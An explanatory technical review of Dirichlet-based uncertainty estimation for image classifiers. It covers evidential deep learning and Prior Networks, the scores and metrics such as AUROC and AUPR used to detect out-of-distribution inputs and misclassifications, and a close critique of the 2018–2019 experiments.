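# How well Dirichlet-based uncertainty methods detect unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications

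## What is being tested and how it is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes any picture of the right size and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A network that has learned only handwritten digits will still divide 100% among the ten digits when given a photograph of a cat, because it has no output for "none of these". Uncertainty estimation adds a number to each prediction that should rise when the prediction deserves less trust, so that a person or another program can step in.

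Dirichlet-based methods, which appeared in 2018, are one way to get that number. Instead of a single set of class probabilities, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets. These methods are attractive because they save computation. One pass through one network gives both a class and a measure of ignorance, while the main rivals need several passes. Researchers disagree about how good the measure is. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) reported that their version beat the standard alternatives at detecting unfamiliar images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found two Dirichlet-based methods among the worst performers at the same task, using the benchmark in their software package, *probly*. Judging such claims requires knowing where the scores come from and how the experimenters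 graded them.

### Scores from ordinary classifiers

An ordinary classifier ends in one number z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The easiest uncertainty score to compute is the highest of these probabilities, and a lower value means a more doubtful prediction. A related score is the predictive entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when K classes share it equally. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the highest probability as the standard of comparison for later methods. Either score, when computed from an ordinary network's output, serves as the softmax baseline.

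Softmax probabilities are misleading when taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, attribute the problem to extrapolation, because the z values can keep growing far from the training data and the exponential then pushes one class towards probability 1. The probabilities were more useful for ranking inputs, since the highest probability was greater for a real digit than for a noise image in about 90% of pairs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the highest probability as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

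Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani left it running at prediction time, sent the same input through the network many times with different units off, and averaged the outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks, five by default, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights.

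Both methods provide more than an average prediction. Suppose two networks face a two-class problem. If each gives 0.5 to both classes, their predictions agree and indicate that the input is ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 to the first class and the other gives 0.9 to the second, the average is again 0.5, but the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The mutual information score measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 in the first case and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 in the second.

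The two cases match the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as noise or overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) explains that it shrinks as data accumulate. Ensembles and dropout already provide an epistemic score, but they require more computation. A five-member ensemble, for example, needs five training runs and five passes per image.

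### What a Dirichlet distribution adds

*A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* introduces the Dirichlet distribution with the example of estimating the face probabilities of a K-sided die. Each face starts with a pseudo-count, say 1, which increases by 1 whenever that face comes up. The counts α_1 to α_K are the concentration parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of face probabilities is after the rolls so far. The sum of the parameters, S, is the Dirichlet strength (Malinin and Gales write it α_0 and call it the precision). The mean probability of face k is α_k/S. With more rolls, S grows and the distribution tightens around its mean.

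The die analogy works less well for images. Almost every image is unique, so there is no record of how often a given image turned out to be a cat. The network has to produce the counts from the pixels alone, and nothing guarantees that these counts will be smaller for unfamiliar inputs, as real counts would be.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, make the counting explicit. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. The uncertainty mass, or vacuity, is K/S. With no evidence every α_k is 1, S equals K, and the vacuity is 1. In a ten-class problem, evidence of 40 for one class and none for the rest gives S = 50, a vacuity of 0.2 and a mean probability of 41/50 = 0.82 for the favoured class. (Ulmer and colleagues print the formula as K/Σ_k(α_k + 1), which agrees with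 K/S only if α there stands for the evidence.)

Two further scores have closed formulas, which Malinin and Gales set out. Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet spreads over the possible sets of probabilities:

h = Σ_k ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(S) − Σ_k (α_k − 1)(ψ(α_k) − ψ(S))

Here Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The value is highest for a flat Dirichlet, with every α_k equal to 1. It can be negative, so only comparisons between inputs mean anything. Mutual information is the ensemble quantity again, with the spread of the Dirichlet taking the place of disagreement between networks:

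I = −Σ_k (α_k/S)(ln(α_k/S) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1))

Three Dirichlets for a three-class problem show how the scores behave.

| | (2, 1, 1) | (20, 10, 10) | (38, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength S | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Highest mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Vacuity K/S | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Mutual information | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Differential entropy | −0.96 | −2.64 | −5.38 |

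The Dirichlets (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) have the same mean, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and therefore the same highest probability and predictive entropy. The first is based on almost no evidence, and the second on a good deal of evidence spread across the three classes. Only a score that depends on S can distinguish them, such as vacuity, which is 0.75 for the first and 0.075 for the second.

An ordinary classifier cannot make that distinction. If α_k = exp(z_k), the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax output, and multiplying every α_k by ten leaves the mean unchanged. As Malinin and Gales point out, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on that mean, so it does not determine S. A Dirichlet-based method needs another way to tie S to familiarity, and three families of method differ mainly in how they do this.

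Evidential deep learning (EDL), which began with Sensoy and colleagues, learns evidence from the labelled training data alone, using a loss that penalizes evidence for wrong classes. Malinin and Gales's Prior Network also trains on a supplied set of unfamiliar examples and learns to give them a flat Dirichlet distribution. The Posterior Network (PostNet), introduced by Charpentier and colleagues in 2020, estimates the density of the training data around an input's learned features and converts it into evidence.

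Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. Ulmer and colleagues use "evidential deep learning" for the whole field and classify Sensoy and colleagues' method as a prior network. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) adds another kind of model, which compresses a trained ensemble into a single Dirichlet network.

### Two detection tasks

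Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures how well an uncertainty score separates test images of the kind the network trained on from images of some other kind. Misclassification detection uses only images of the trained classes and measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel set out both tasks together in 2016, and most later work on Dirichlet-based methods uses both.

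The table above shows why a score can do well at one task and badly at the other. Vacuity is 0.075 for both (20, 10, 10) and (38, 1, 1), but a misclassification detector should treat the first as much riskier. If the means are accurate, the first prediction is wrong half the time and the second is wrong one time in twenty.

OOD detection needs to distinguish (20, 10, 10) from (2, 1, 1). A well-trained network might reasonably return (20, 10, 10) for a blurred animal that could be a cat, a dog or a deer. The image is ambiguous but of a familiar kind, so flagging it as OOD would be a false alarm. An output of (2, 1, 1) suggests an unfamiliar input, but the highest probability is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot separate them.

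Malinin and Gales demonstrated the effect on artificial data made up of three clusters of points. When the clusters were far apart, predictive entropy and differential entropy behaved alike, low among the training data and high elsewhere. When the clusters overlapped, predictive entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, while differential entropy stayed low over the whole training region. On clean digits and photographs, they found little benefit in differential entropy over predictive entropy, which they attributed to the classes in those datasets being distinct. If the usual benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, they leave little room to measure the advantage that a Dirichlet is supposed to have.

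Experimenters therefore tend to use different scores for different tasks. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, to reject likely errors, and epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. *A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* lists the highest probability for misclassification and mutual information for OOD detection in its account of Prior Networks. The highest mean probability does not depend on S, so when a Dirichlet-based method does best at misclassification detection with this score, the gain has to come from how training shaped the mean. Any softmax network can supply a score of the same type.

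### The images

Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, among them frog, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, none of which CIFAR-10 contains.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour images of digits from photographed house numbers, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
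- ImageNet holds larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and is the standard large-scale test.

Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a CIFAR-100 photograph of a wolf is near OOD. The network has no wolf class, but the photograph has the same size and look as the training images, and a wolf looks much like the dogs in CIFAR-10. A house number from SVHN is far OOD for the same classifier. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues treat the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets as near OOD, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (surfaces and patterns) as far OOD.

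Dataset shift changes the images but not the classes. For example, Sensoy and colleagues slowly rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary softmax network classified it correctly at small angles, but called it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, both with high probability. A good score should indicate a likely error at those angles, even though the image is still a 1 and therefore belongs to a trained class.

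An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to fool the network, by too little to change what a person sees. Kopetzki and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that a network classifies correctly until a slight perturbation makes it answer deer or bird. In their setup, the attacker searches for an altered image within a distance r of the original. In a label attack, the attacker looks for an image that the network misclassifies. In an uncertainty attack, which the same researchers introduced, the attacker tries to change the uncertainty score so that an unfamiliar image looks familiar or a familiar one looks unfamiliar.

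These categories overlap. Malinin and Gales counted Semeion, another collection of handwritten digits, as out-of-distribution for an MNIST classifier, although it contains the same ten digits and could also count as a dataset shift. SVHN is a similar case for MNIST because it also contains the digits 0 to 9.

### AUROC and AUPR

Using a score to flag inputs requires a threshold, and every threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

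That lets us compute an AUROC by counting pairs. Suppose three in-distribution images have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images have scores of 0.3 and 0.5. There are six pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. The OOD image at 0.5 scores higher than all three in-distribution images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than those at 0.1 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, which many papers print as 83. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

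Malinin and Gales used the highest softmax probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.901 against SVHN and 0.864 against CIFAR-100, whose images more closely resemble those in CIFAR-10.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When the number of classes is fixed, vacuity and the negative of S rank every input identically, so they have the same AUROC. Swapping which group counts as positive also leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score is flipped too.

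The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on that choice. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector has flagged. One simple way to compute the area is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each positive. In the five-image example, with OOD as positive, the OOD images are first (0.5) and third on the list, where the precision is 1 and 2/3. The average is 0.83, which matches the AUROC here by coincidence.

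If the test instead contains ten copies of each in-distribution image, the same detector puts 50 of 60 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC does not change. But ten images with a score of 0.4 now rank above the second OOD image, where precision drops to 2/12, and the AUPR falls to 0.58. The chance level also falls, from about 2/5 to about 2/32, because a random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives.

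The sizes of the test sets affect the AUPR that a random score gets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032. If a study trains on CIFAR-10 and evaluates on both full test sets, a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.72 when SVHN is the positive class and 0.28 when CIFAR-10 is. An AUPR of 0.80 would be weak in the first case and respectable in the second, so readers can't interpret an AUPR unless the paper names its positive class.

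Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUPR with each class as the positive one, alongside the chance level. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 97% with the scenes as positive (chance 67%) and 89% with CIFAR-10 as positive (chance 33%), while the AUROC was 95% either way. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call the two versions AUPR-Out and AUPR-In. Malinin and Gales balanced the classes in their main MNIST test by drawing 15,000 foreign characters to match 15,000 digits, so chance is 50% for both versions.

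In misclassification detection, if errors are the positive class, the share of positives is the classifier's error rate. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, this rate was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-100. The softmax score ranked errors less well on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 87 compared with 93 on CIFAR-10, but its AUPR for errors was 62 compared with 43 because there were more errors to find. So when two methods differ in accuracy, a higher AUPR for errors may only reflect a weaker classifier. If correct predictions are the positive class, an accurate classifier leaves little room to improve on chance. On MNIST, the chance AUPR was already 98, so the reported 100 was only two points higher.

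Hofman and colleagues evaluate error detection differently, using selective prediction. The classifier abstains on the test images it is most uncertain about, and the experimenters plot its accuracy on the remaining images as the rejected share rises from zero towards 100%. The result is the area under this curve. This is closer to how someone would use an uncertainty score, but the result also depends on the network's accuracy, because a more accurate network's curve starts higher, before any images are rejected.

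## The first evidential test on digits and CIFAR-10 images, 2018

When Sensoy and colleagues introduced EDL in 2018, they tested OOD detection mainly with curves showing how uncertain their network was about unfamiliar images, and they reported neither AUROC nor AUPR. They claimed "unprecedented success" at OOD detection. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) still treats their loss as the "vanilla" form of the method, so it matters what these first experiments could establish.

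### How the network learns to withhold evidence

Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The outputs serve as the evidence e_k. For each training image, the loss is

L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ_t · KL

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_k = α_k/S is the mean probability. The first two sums add up to the expected squared error, which is the average squared distance between the correct answer and probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The first sum is the squared distance between the mean and the correct answer, and the second is the variance around the mean.

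The last term penalizes misleading evidence. It resets the correct class's α to 1, so that evidence for the right answer is not penalized, and then uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting Dirichlet is from a flat one.

In the earlier ten-class example, the network produces evidence of 40 for one class and none for the rest. If that class is correct, the loss is about 0.04. If it is wrong, the squared error is 1.64 and the KL term adds 13.4 at full weight. With no evidence for any class, the loss is 0.98. For training images the network can't classify, producing no evidence therefore gives a lower loss on average than confidently picking a class.

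The penalty's weight, λ_t, rises by 0.1 with each pass through the training data and reaches 1 at the tenth pass. Sensoy and colleagues phased in the penalty because a strong one at the start could make the network output a flat Dirichlet for images it would later have learned to classify.

They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found them less stable and prone to assigning too much belief to a class. In the demonstration notebook *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Sensoy trained MNIST networks with these two losses and with the squared-error loss. With squared error, correctly classified test digits averaged a total evidence of 56. With the logarithmic losses and an exponential output in place of the ReLU, the averages were about 15,000 and 20,000, although all three networks had nearly the same accuracy. The amount of evidence therefore depends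 heavily on the choice of loss and output function.

Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for a 0. Sixes also contain circles, so training on them can reduce the evidence the network assigns to that stroke. Training makes no similar correction for letters with round strokes, so only an experiment can show whether the network assigns little evidence to letters.

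### The networks in the comparison

The experimental setup came from *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Louizos and Welling, 2017), which compared several kinds of Bayesian neural network, along with dropout and a deep ensemble. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight and averages the predictions of many networks sampled from those distributions.

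Sensoy and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on MNIST digits and then gave it images of letters from the notMNIST dataset. In the other, they trained a larger LeNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave it photographs from the other five. The CIFAR test is harder because the familiar and unfamiliar photographs come from the same collection.

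| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | Accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with weight decay | 99.4 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
| Bayesian, Gaussian weights | 99.1 | 78 |
| Bayesian, log-uniform prior | 99.1 | 77 |
| Bayesian, normalizing flows | 99.3 | 84 |
| EDL | 99.3 | 83 |

EDL was about as accurate as the best alternatives, which supports the claim that the new output layer does not reduce accuracy, at least in small networks. Sensoy's notebook uses dropout as well as the new loss to train the evidential network. If the team did the same on CIFAR, dropout could explain much of EDL's seven-point lead over the softmax network there, because the dropout baseline reached 84%.

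All twelve baseline accuracies match the error rates that Louizos and Welling had published a year earlier, which suggests that Sensoy and colleagues reused those results. But Louizos and Welling trained on airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, whereas Sensoy and colleagues report training on dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Either the 2018 paper swaps the two groups by mistake, or it compares CIFAR accuracies from networks trained on different classes. A mistaken swap seems more likely, because Sensoy and colleagues describe their training classes as the first five in CIFAR-10, which are the five that Louizos and Welling used.

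The ensemble may also have been a weak baseline. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that, in a network without convolutional layers, ensembles estimated uncertainty better than dropout on the same digits-and-letters task. Louizos and Welling did not see that advantage with LeNet and suspected that their ensemble needed more tuning.

### Entropy on unfamiliar images

For the OOD comparison, Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by its predictive entropy, which for EDL is the entropy of the mean probabilities α_k/S. They used entropy instead of vacuity so that all the methods could be scored the same way. This was fair to the baselines, but the main experiment therefore did not test vacuity, which is the quantity a Dirichlet adds to a softmax output.

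The results are plotted as cumulative curves, which show the share of unfamiliar images with entropy at or below each value. If a network is confident about most letters, its curve rises steeply at low entropy. If it gives every letter equal probabilities, its curve stays at zero until the maximum entropy, ln 10 (about 2.30). EDL's curve was the closest to this ideal in both tests.

Sensoy and colleagues gave no numbers for the curves, but Haußmann, Gerwinn and Kandemir (2019) did in *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original. They repeated the design with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in place of the letters, and measured the area under each curve, where lower is better. EDL scored 0.132 on clothing and 0.451 on the unseen CIFAR classes, while dropout scored 0.429 and 0.946. The area equals the maximum entropy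 minus the average entropy, so EDL's average entropy was about 94% of the maximum on clothing and 72% on CIFAR, compared with 81% and 41% for dropout.

EDL was less confident about unfamiliar images than the alternatives were. But to detect unfamiliar images, a method must also be less confident about them than about familiar ones, and the curves don't include familiar images.

A softmax network whose z value for its chosen digit is 10 higher than for any other gives that digit a probability of 0.9996. Dividing all the z values by 100 before applying softmax doesn't change which digit the network chooses, so its accuracy stays the same, but the probability falls to 0.11 and the entropy rises to about 2.30. If the same happens for every image, familiar or not, the cumulative curve for letters will look nearly perfect, even though the network has learned nothing new about the difference between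 digits and letters.

Conversely, a network that gives every letter an entropy of 0.8 and every digit an entropy of 0.1 will have a curve that looks poor but a perfect AUROC of 1.

Haußmann and colleagues' results show how much the curves can improve when a network is trained to be less certain in general. They trained a Bayesian version of EDL with and without a penalty that pulls predictions on the training images towards a flat Dirichlet. The area under the curve for clothing images was 1.512 without the penalty and 0.055 with it. The penalty presumably made the network less certain about digits too, but they measured entropy only on the clothing. Test error fell slightly, from 0.81% to 0.66%, but this doesn't show whether the network became less certain about digits, because a network can classify accurately with very flat probabilities.

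Better measures were available in 2018. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had plotted entropies for known and unknown classes, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had been reporting AUROC since 2016. NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the EDL paper, published three reviews of it. One reviewer doubted the paper's novelty but considered its experiments rigorous. None of the three asked for an AUROC or for curves on familiar images.

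The experiment therefore does not fully support the claim of success at OOD detection. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks of this kind are often overconfident on OOD images. To improve on the method, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added artificially generated OOD examples to the training in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers Using Generative Models*.

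### Uncertainty on familiar images

On familiar images, Sensoy and colleagues rejected every prediction whose vacuity exceeded a threshold and plotted EDL's accuracy on the rest. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy rose on both datasets, reaching 100% on the most certain predictions. EDL's vacuity therefore gives some indication of which predictions are wrong.

The plot doesn't show how many images remain at each threshold. A classifier that is right on its ten most certain images and ordinary on the other 9,990 would also reach 100%. EDL was already right on 99.3% of MNIST images, which left little room to improve. The plot also has no curves for dropout, the ensemble or the softmax network, so it doesn't show whether EDL finds errors better than they do.

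In Sensoy's notebook, wrongly classified MNIST test digits received average evidence of 2.6, compared with 56 for correct ones. These averages correspond to vacuities of about 0.79 and 0.15. This large gap makes it likely that an EDL network would separate MNIST digits from letters reasonably well, but it does not show that EDL would do so better than a softmax network.

By the same figures, EDL also seems less confident about ordinary digits. With evidence of 56, all for one class, the chosen digit has a mean probability of 0.86 and the predictive entropy is 0.70. A softmax network that gives its chosen digit 99% has an entropy below 0.08. Some of EDL's higher entropy on letters may therefore be part of a general increase that also affects digits.

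The most vivid demonstration is a rotated image of a 1, which the softmax network misclassified as a 2 and then a 5. After about 50 degrees of rotation, EDL's class probabilities dropped sharply and its uncertainty rose. But this is a single image, taken from the training set in the notebook, and EDL is compared only with a softmax network.

The notebook includes two more single examples. When Sensoy overlaid a 0 and a 6, the softmax network predicted 0 with a probability of 0.90, while the squared-error EDL network assigned no evidence to any digit. With the two digits side by side, the softmax network predicted 2 with a probability of 0.775, and the EDL network again assigned no evidence to any digit. These cases show the behaviour the loss was meant to produce, but not how often it occurs.

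### The fast-gradient attack

The last experiment used adversarial images made with the Fast Gradient Sign method. This method computes whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it. Sensoy and colleagues attacked each network using its own weights and plotted accuracy and average uncertainty against ε.

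On MNIST, dropout was the most accurate method but was confident even when wrong, whereas EDL was much less confident in its errors. On the CIFAR classes, EDL was again more uncertain about its wrong predictions, while the other methods were overconfident.

A network without a Dirichlet had already produced a similar result on MNIST. When Louizos and Welling ran this attack on their normalizing-flow network, its accuracy fell almost to chance while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. With dropout, the top class still had an average probability above 0.7. On CIFAR, all the methods they tested were overconfident, so EDL's result there is more notable than its MNIST result.

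Sensoy and colleagues left the deep ensemble out of this test because its training already included adversarial images, which would have given it an unfair advantage over the other methods. They could have trained an ensemble on clean images instead. Without one, the test does not compare EDL with one of its main alternatives.

"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" describes the outcome as "endurance against adversarial perturbations". The MNIST result supports this in the limited sense that EDL's confidence falls along with its accuracy under the Fast Gradient Sign attack, but not in the sense that EDL keeps giving correct answers, since dropout did so more often. The attack takes only one step and tries only to change the predicted class, so the result is little evidence of how EDL handles attacks on the uncertainty score itself, which other researchers tested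 later.

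## Prior Networks trained with examples of unfamiliar data, 2018 to 2021

EDL's training did not directly lower the evidence for unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales addressed this in their Prior Network, also from 2018, by training it on additional images that belonged to none of its classes (outliers).

Prior Networks usually detected unfamiliar images much better than ordinary classifiers, dropout or ensembles, but those methods were trained without outliers. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) later trained a softmax network with the same outliers, and it beat the standard Prior Network on seven of nine tests.

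### The original objective

For a labelled image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet centred near the correct class. For an outlier, the target is the flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales minimized

L = E_in KL[Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α(x))] + E_out KL[Dir(1) ‖ Dir(α(x))]

Here E_in is the average over the labelled images, E_out is the average over the outliers, α(x) is the network's output for image x, α̂ is the target for the image's class, and Dir(1) is the flat Dirichlet. KL[P ‖ Q] is large when P puts weight where Q puts almost none, so the order of P and Q matters. The forward KL divergence puts the target first.

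The sharp targets had a Dirichlet strength of 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN. A target with all its weight on one class is hard to optimize towards, so the pair moved a little of the weight to the other classes. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they also added the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Nobody can collect a representative sample of every input a classifier might receive, so the outliers used in training have to stand in for unfamiliar inputs in general. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images from a statistical model of the digits, increasing the variation so that the images fell at the edge of what digits look like. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers for SVHN and CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10.

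### The 2018 results

The baselines were an ordinary softmax network and Monte Carlo dropout applied to that network, with no deep ensemble. The table gives OOD detection AUROC in percent, using the better of two scores for the softmax network and the best of three for dropout. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, LSUN photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet small images from 200 ImageNet classes.

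| Trained on | OOD test set | Softmax | Dropout | Prior Network, top probability | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Semeion | 92.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 94.2 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
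| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

The Prior Network performed best in every comparison. In two of them, SVHN against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the test images came from the same dataset as the outliers used in training, and Malinin and Gales acknowledge that high scores are expected there.

The Prior Network's top probability scored at most half a point below its differential entropy. Top probability does not depend on S, so most of the gain came from a change in the class probabilities, which a softmax network could also learn from the same outliers.

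The results for misclassification detection were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network's best AUROC was 92.2, compared with 92.4 for softmax and 92.5 for dropout. On MNIST, it was 99.0, compared with 98.6 for softmax and 97.2 for dropout. On SVHN, the Prior Network had a lower AUROC than the baselines.

Malinin and Gales based their claim of better misclassification detection mainly on AUPR, with errors as the positive class. On CIFAR-10 the Prior Network reached 52.7, compared with 48.7 for softmax, but it also misclassified more images (8.5% compared with 8.0%), and a higher error rate alone raises AUPR. If the ROC curve is unchanged, the higher error rate can account for at most about 1.7 of the 4 points, so the Prior Network probably did rank more errors among its most uncertain predictions. On MNIST, AUPR was 43.6 compared with 26.6, but the Prior Network misclassified only about 90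 digits (0.6%) and softmax about 60 (0.4%).

The highest class probability was again the best score for detecting misclassifications. On CIFAR-10, differential entropy had an AUPR of 45.5, worse than the softmax baseline.

### Why the KL divergence changed direction

The Dirichlet scores did perform differently from the others in one 2018 experiment. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST images in both training and testing, which made many digits hard to tell apart. The AUROC for detecting Omniglot characters from the softmax network's entropy fell from 98.8 to 58.4. With the Prior Network, the AUROC was still 99.8 using differential entropy, but 22.3 using mutual information. The second figure is far below chance, and means that when a noisy digit was paired with an Omniglot character, the digit had the higher mutual information more than three quarters of the time.

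*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified a fault in the forward objective that would explain this. When classes overlap, near-identical images have different labels, and the network has to fit one Dirichlet to several conflicting targets.

Suppose an image in a three-class problem is equally likely to have any of the three labels, and the target Dirichlet parameters are (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101). The ideal output would be a sharp Dirichlet around equal probabilities, because the image is familiar but ambiguous. But the forward KL divergence heavily penalizes an output that puts almost no weight where a target has a lot, so the best compromise spreads out to cover all three corners, with parameters of roughly (0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Because these parameters are below 1, most of the weight is near the corners and little is in the middle.

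The 2019 objective swaps the order:

L = E_in KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(β_y)] + γ · E_out KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1)]

Here β_y is the target for class y, with a large value such as 101 for that class and 1 for every other, and γ sets the weight of the outliers. In this direction, conflicting labels have the same effect as a single target whose parameters are the average of the individual targets' parameters. For the ambiguous image, that average is about (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which is the sharp, centred Dirichlet that the method is meant to produce.

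| | Ambiguous image, forward KL | Ambiguous image, reverse KL | Outlier (flat Dirichlet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Strength S | 0.66 | 103 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Differential entropy | −4.2 | −3.5 | −0.7 |

With the forward objective, mutual information is higher for the ambiguous familiar image than for the outlier, when it should be lower. Differential entropy is still higher for the outlier, because it is highest for a flat Dirichlet. This matches the noisy-digit experiment. With the reverse objective, both scores are higher for the outlier. Malinin and Gales confirmed the problem with the forward objective on three overlapping clusters of artificial points, where mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data.

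The half of the reverse objective that applies to labelled images contains a scaled version of one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues had tried.

### The comparison with ensembles

The image experiments in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) included a deep ensemble of five networks. Without the extra cross-entropy loss, the forward Prior Network misclassified 14.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 7.5% for the reverse version, 8.0% for a single ordinary network and 6.6% for the ensemble. The ensemble was also the most accurate on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. According to *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), a Prior Network usually predicts about as well as a single network and worse than an ensemble.

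Every method used mutual information to detect OOD inputs. The outliers were CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and TinyImageNet images for the CIFAR-100 networks. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Trained on | OOD test set | Ensemble | Forward Prior Network | Reverse Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
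| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
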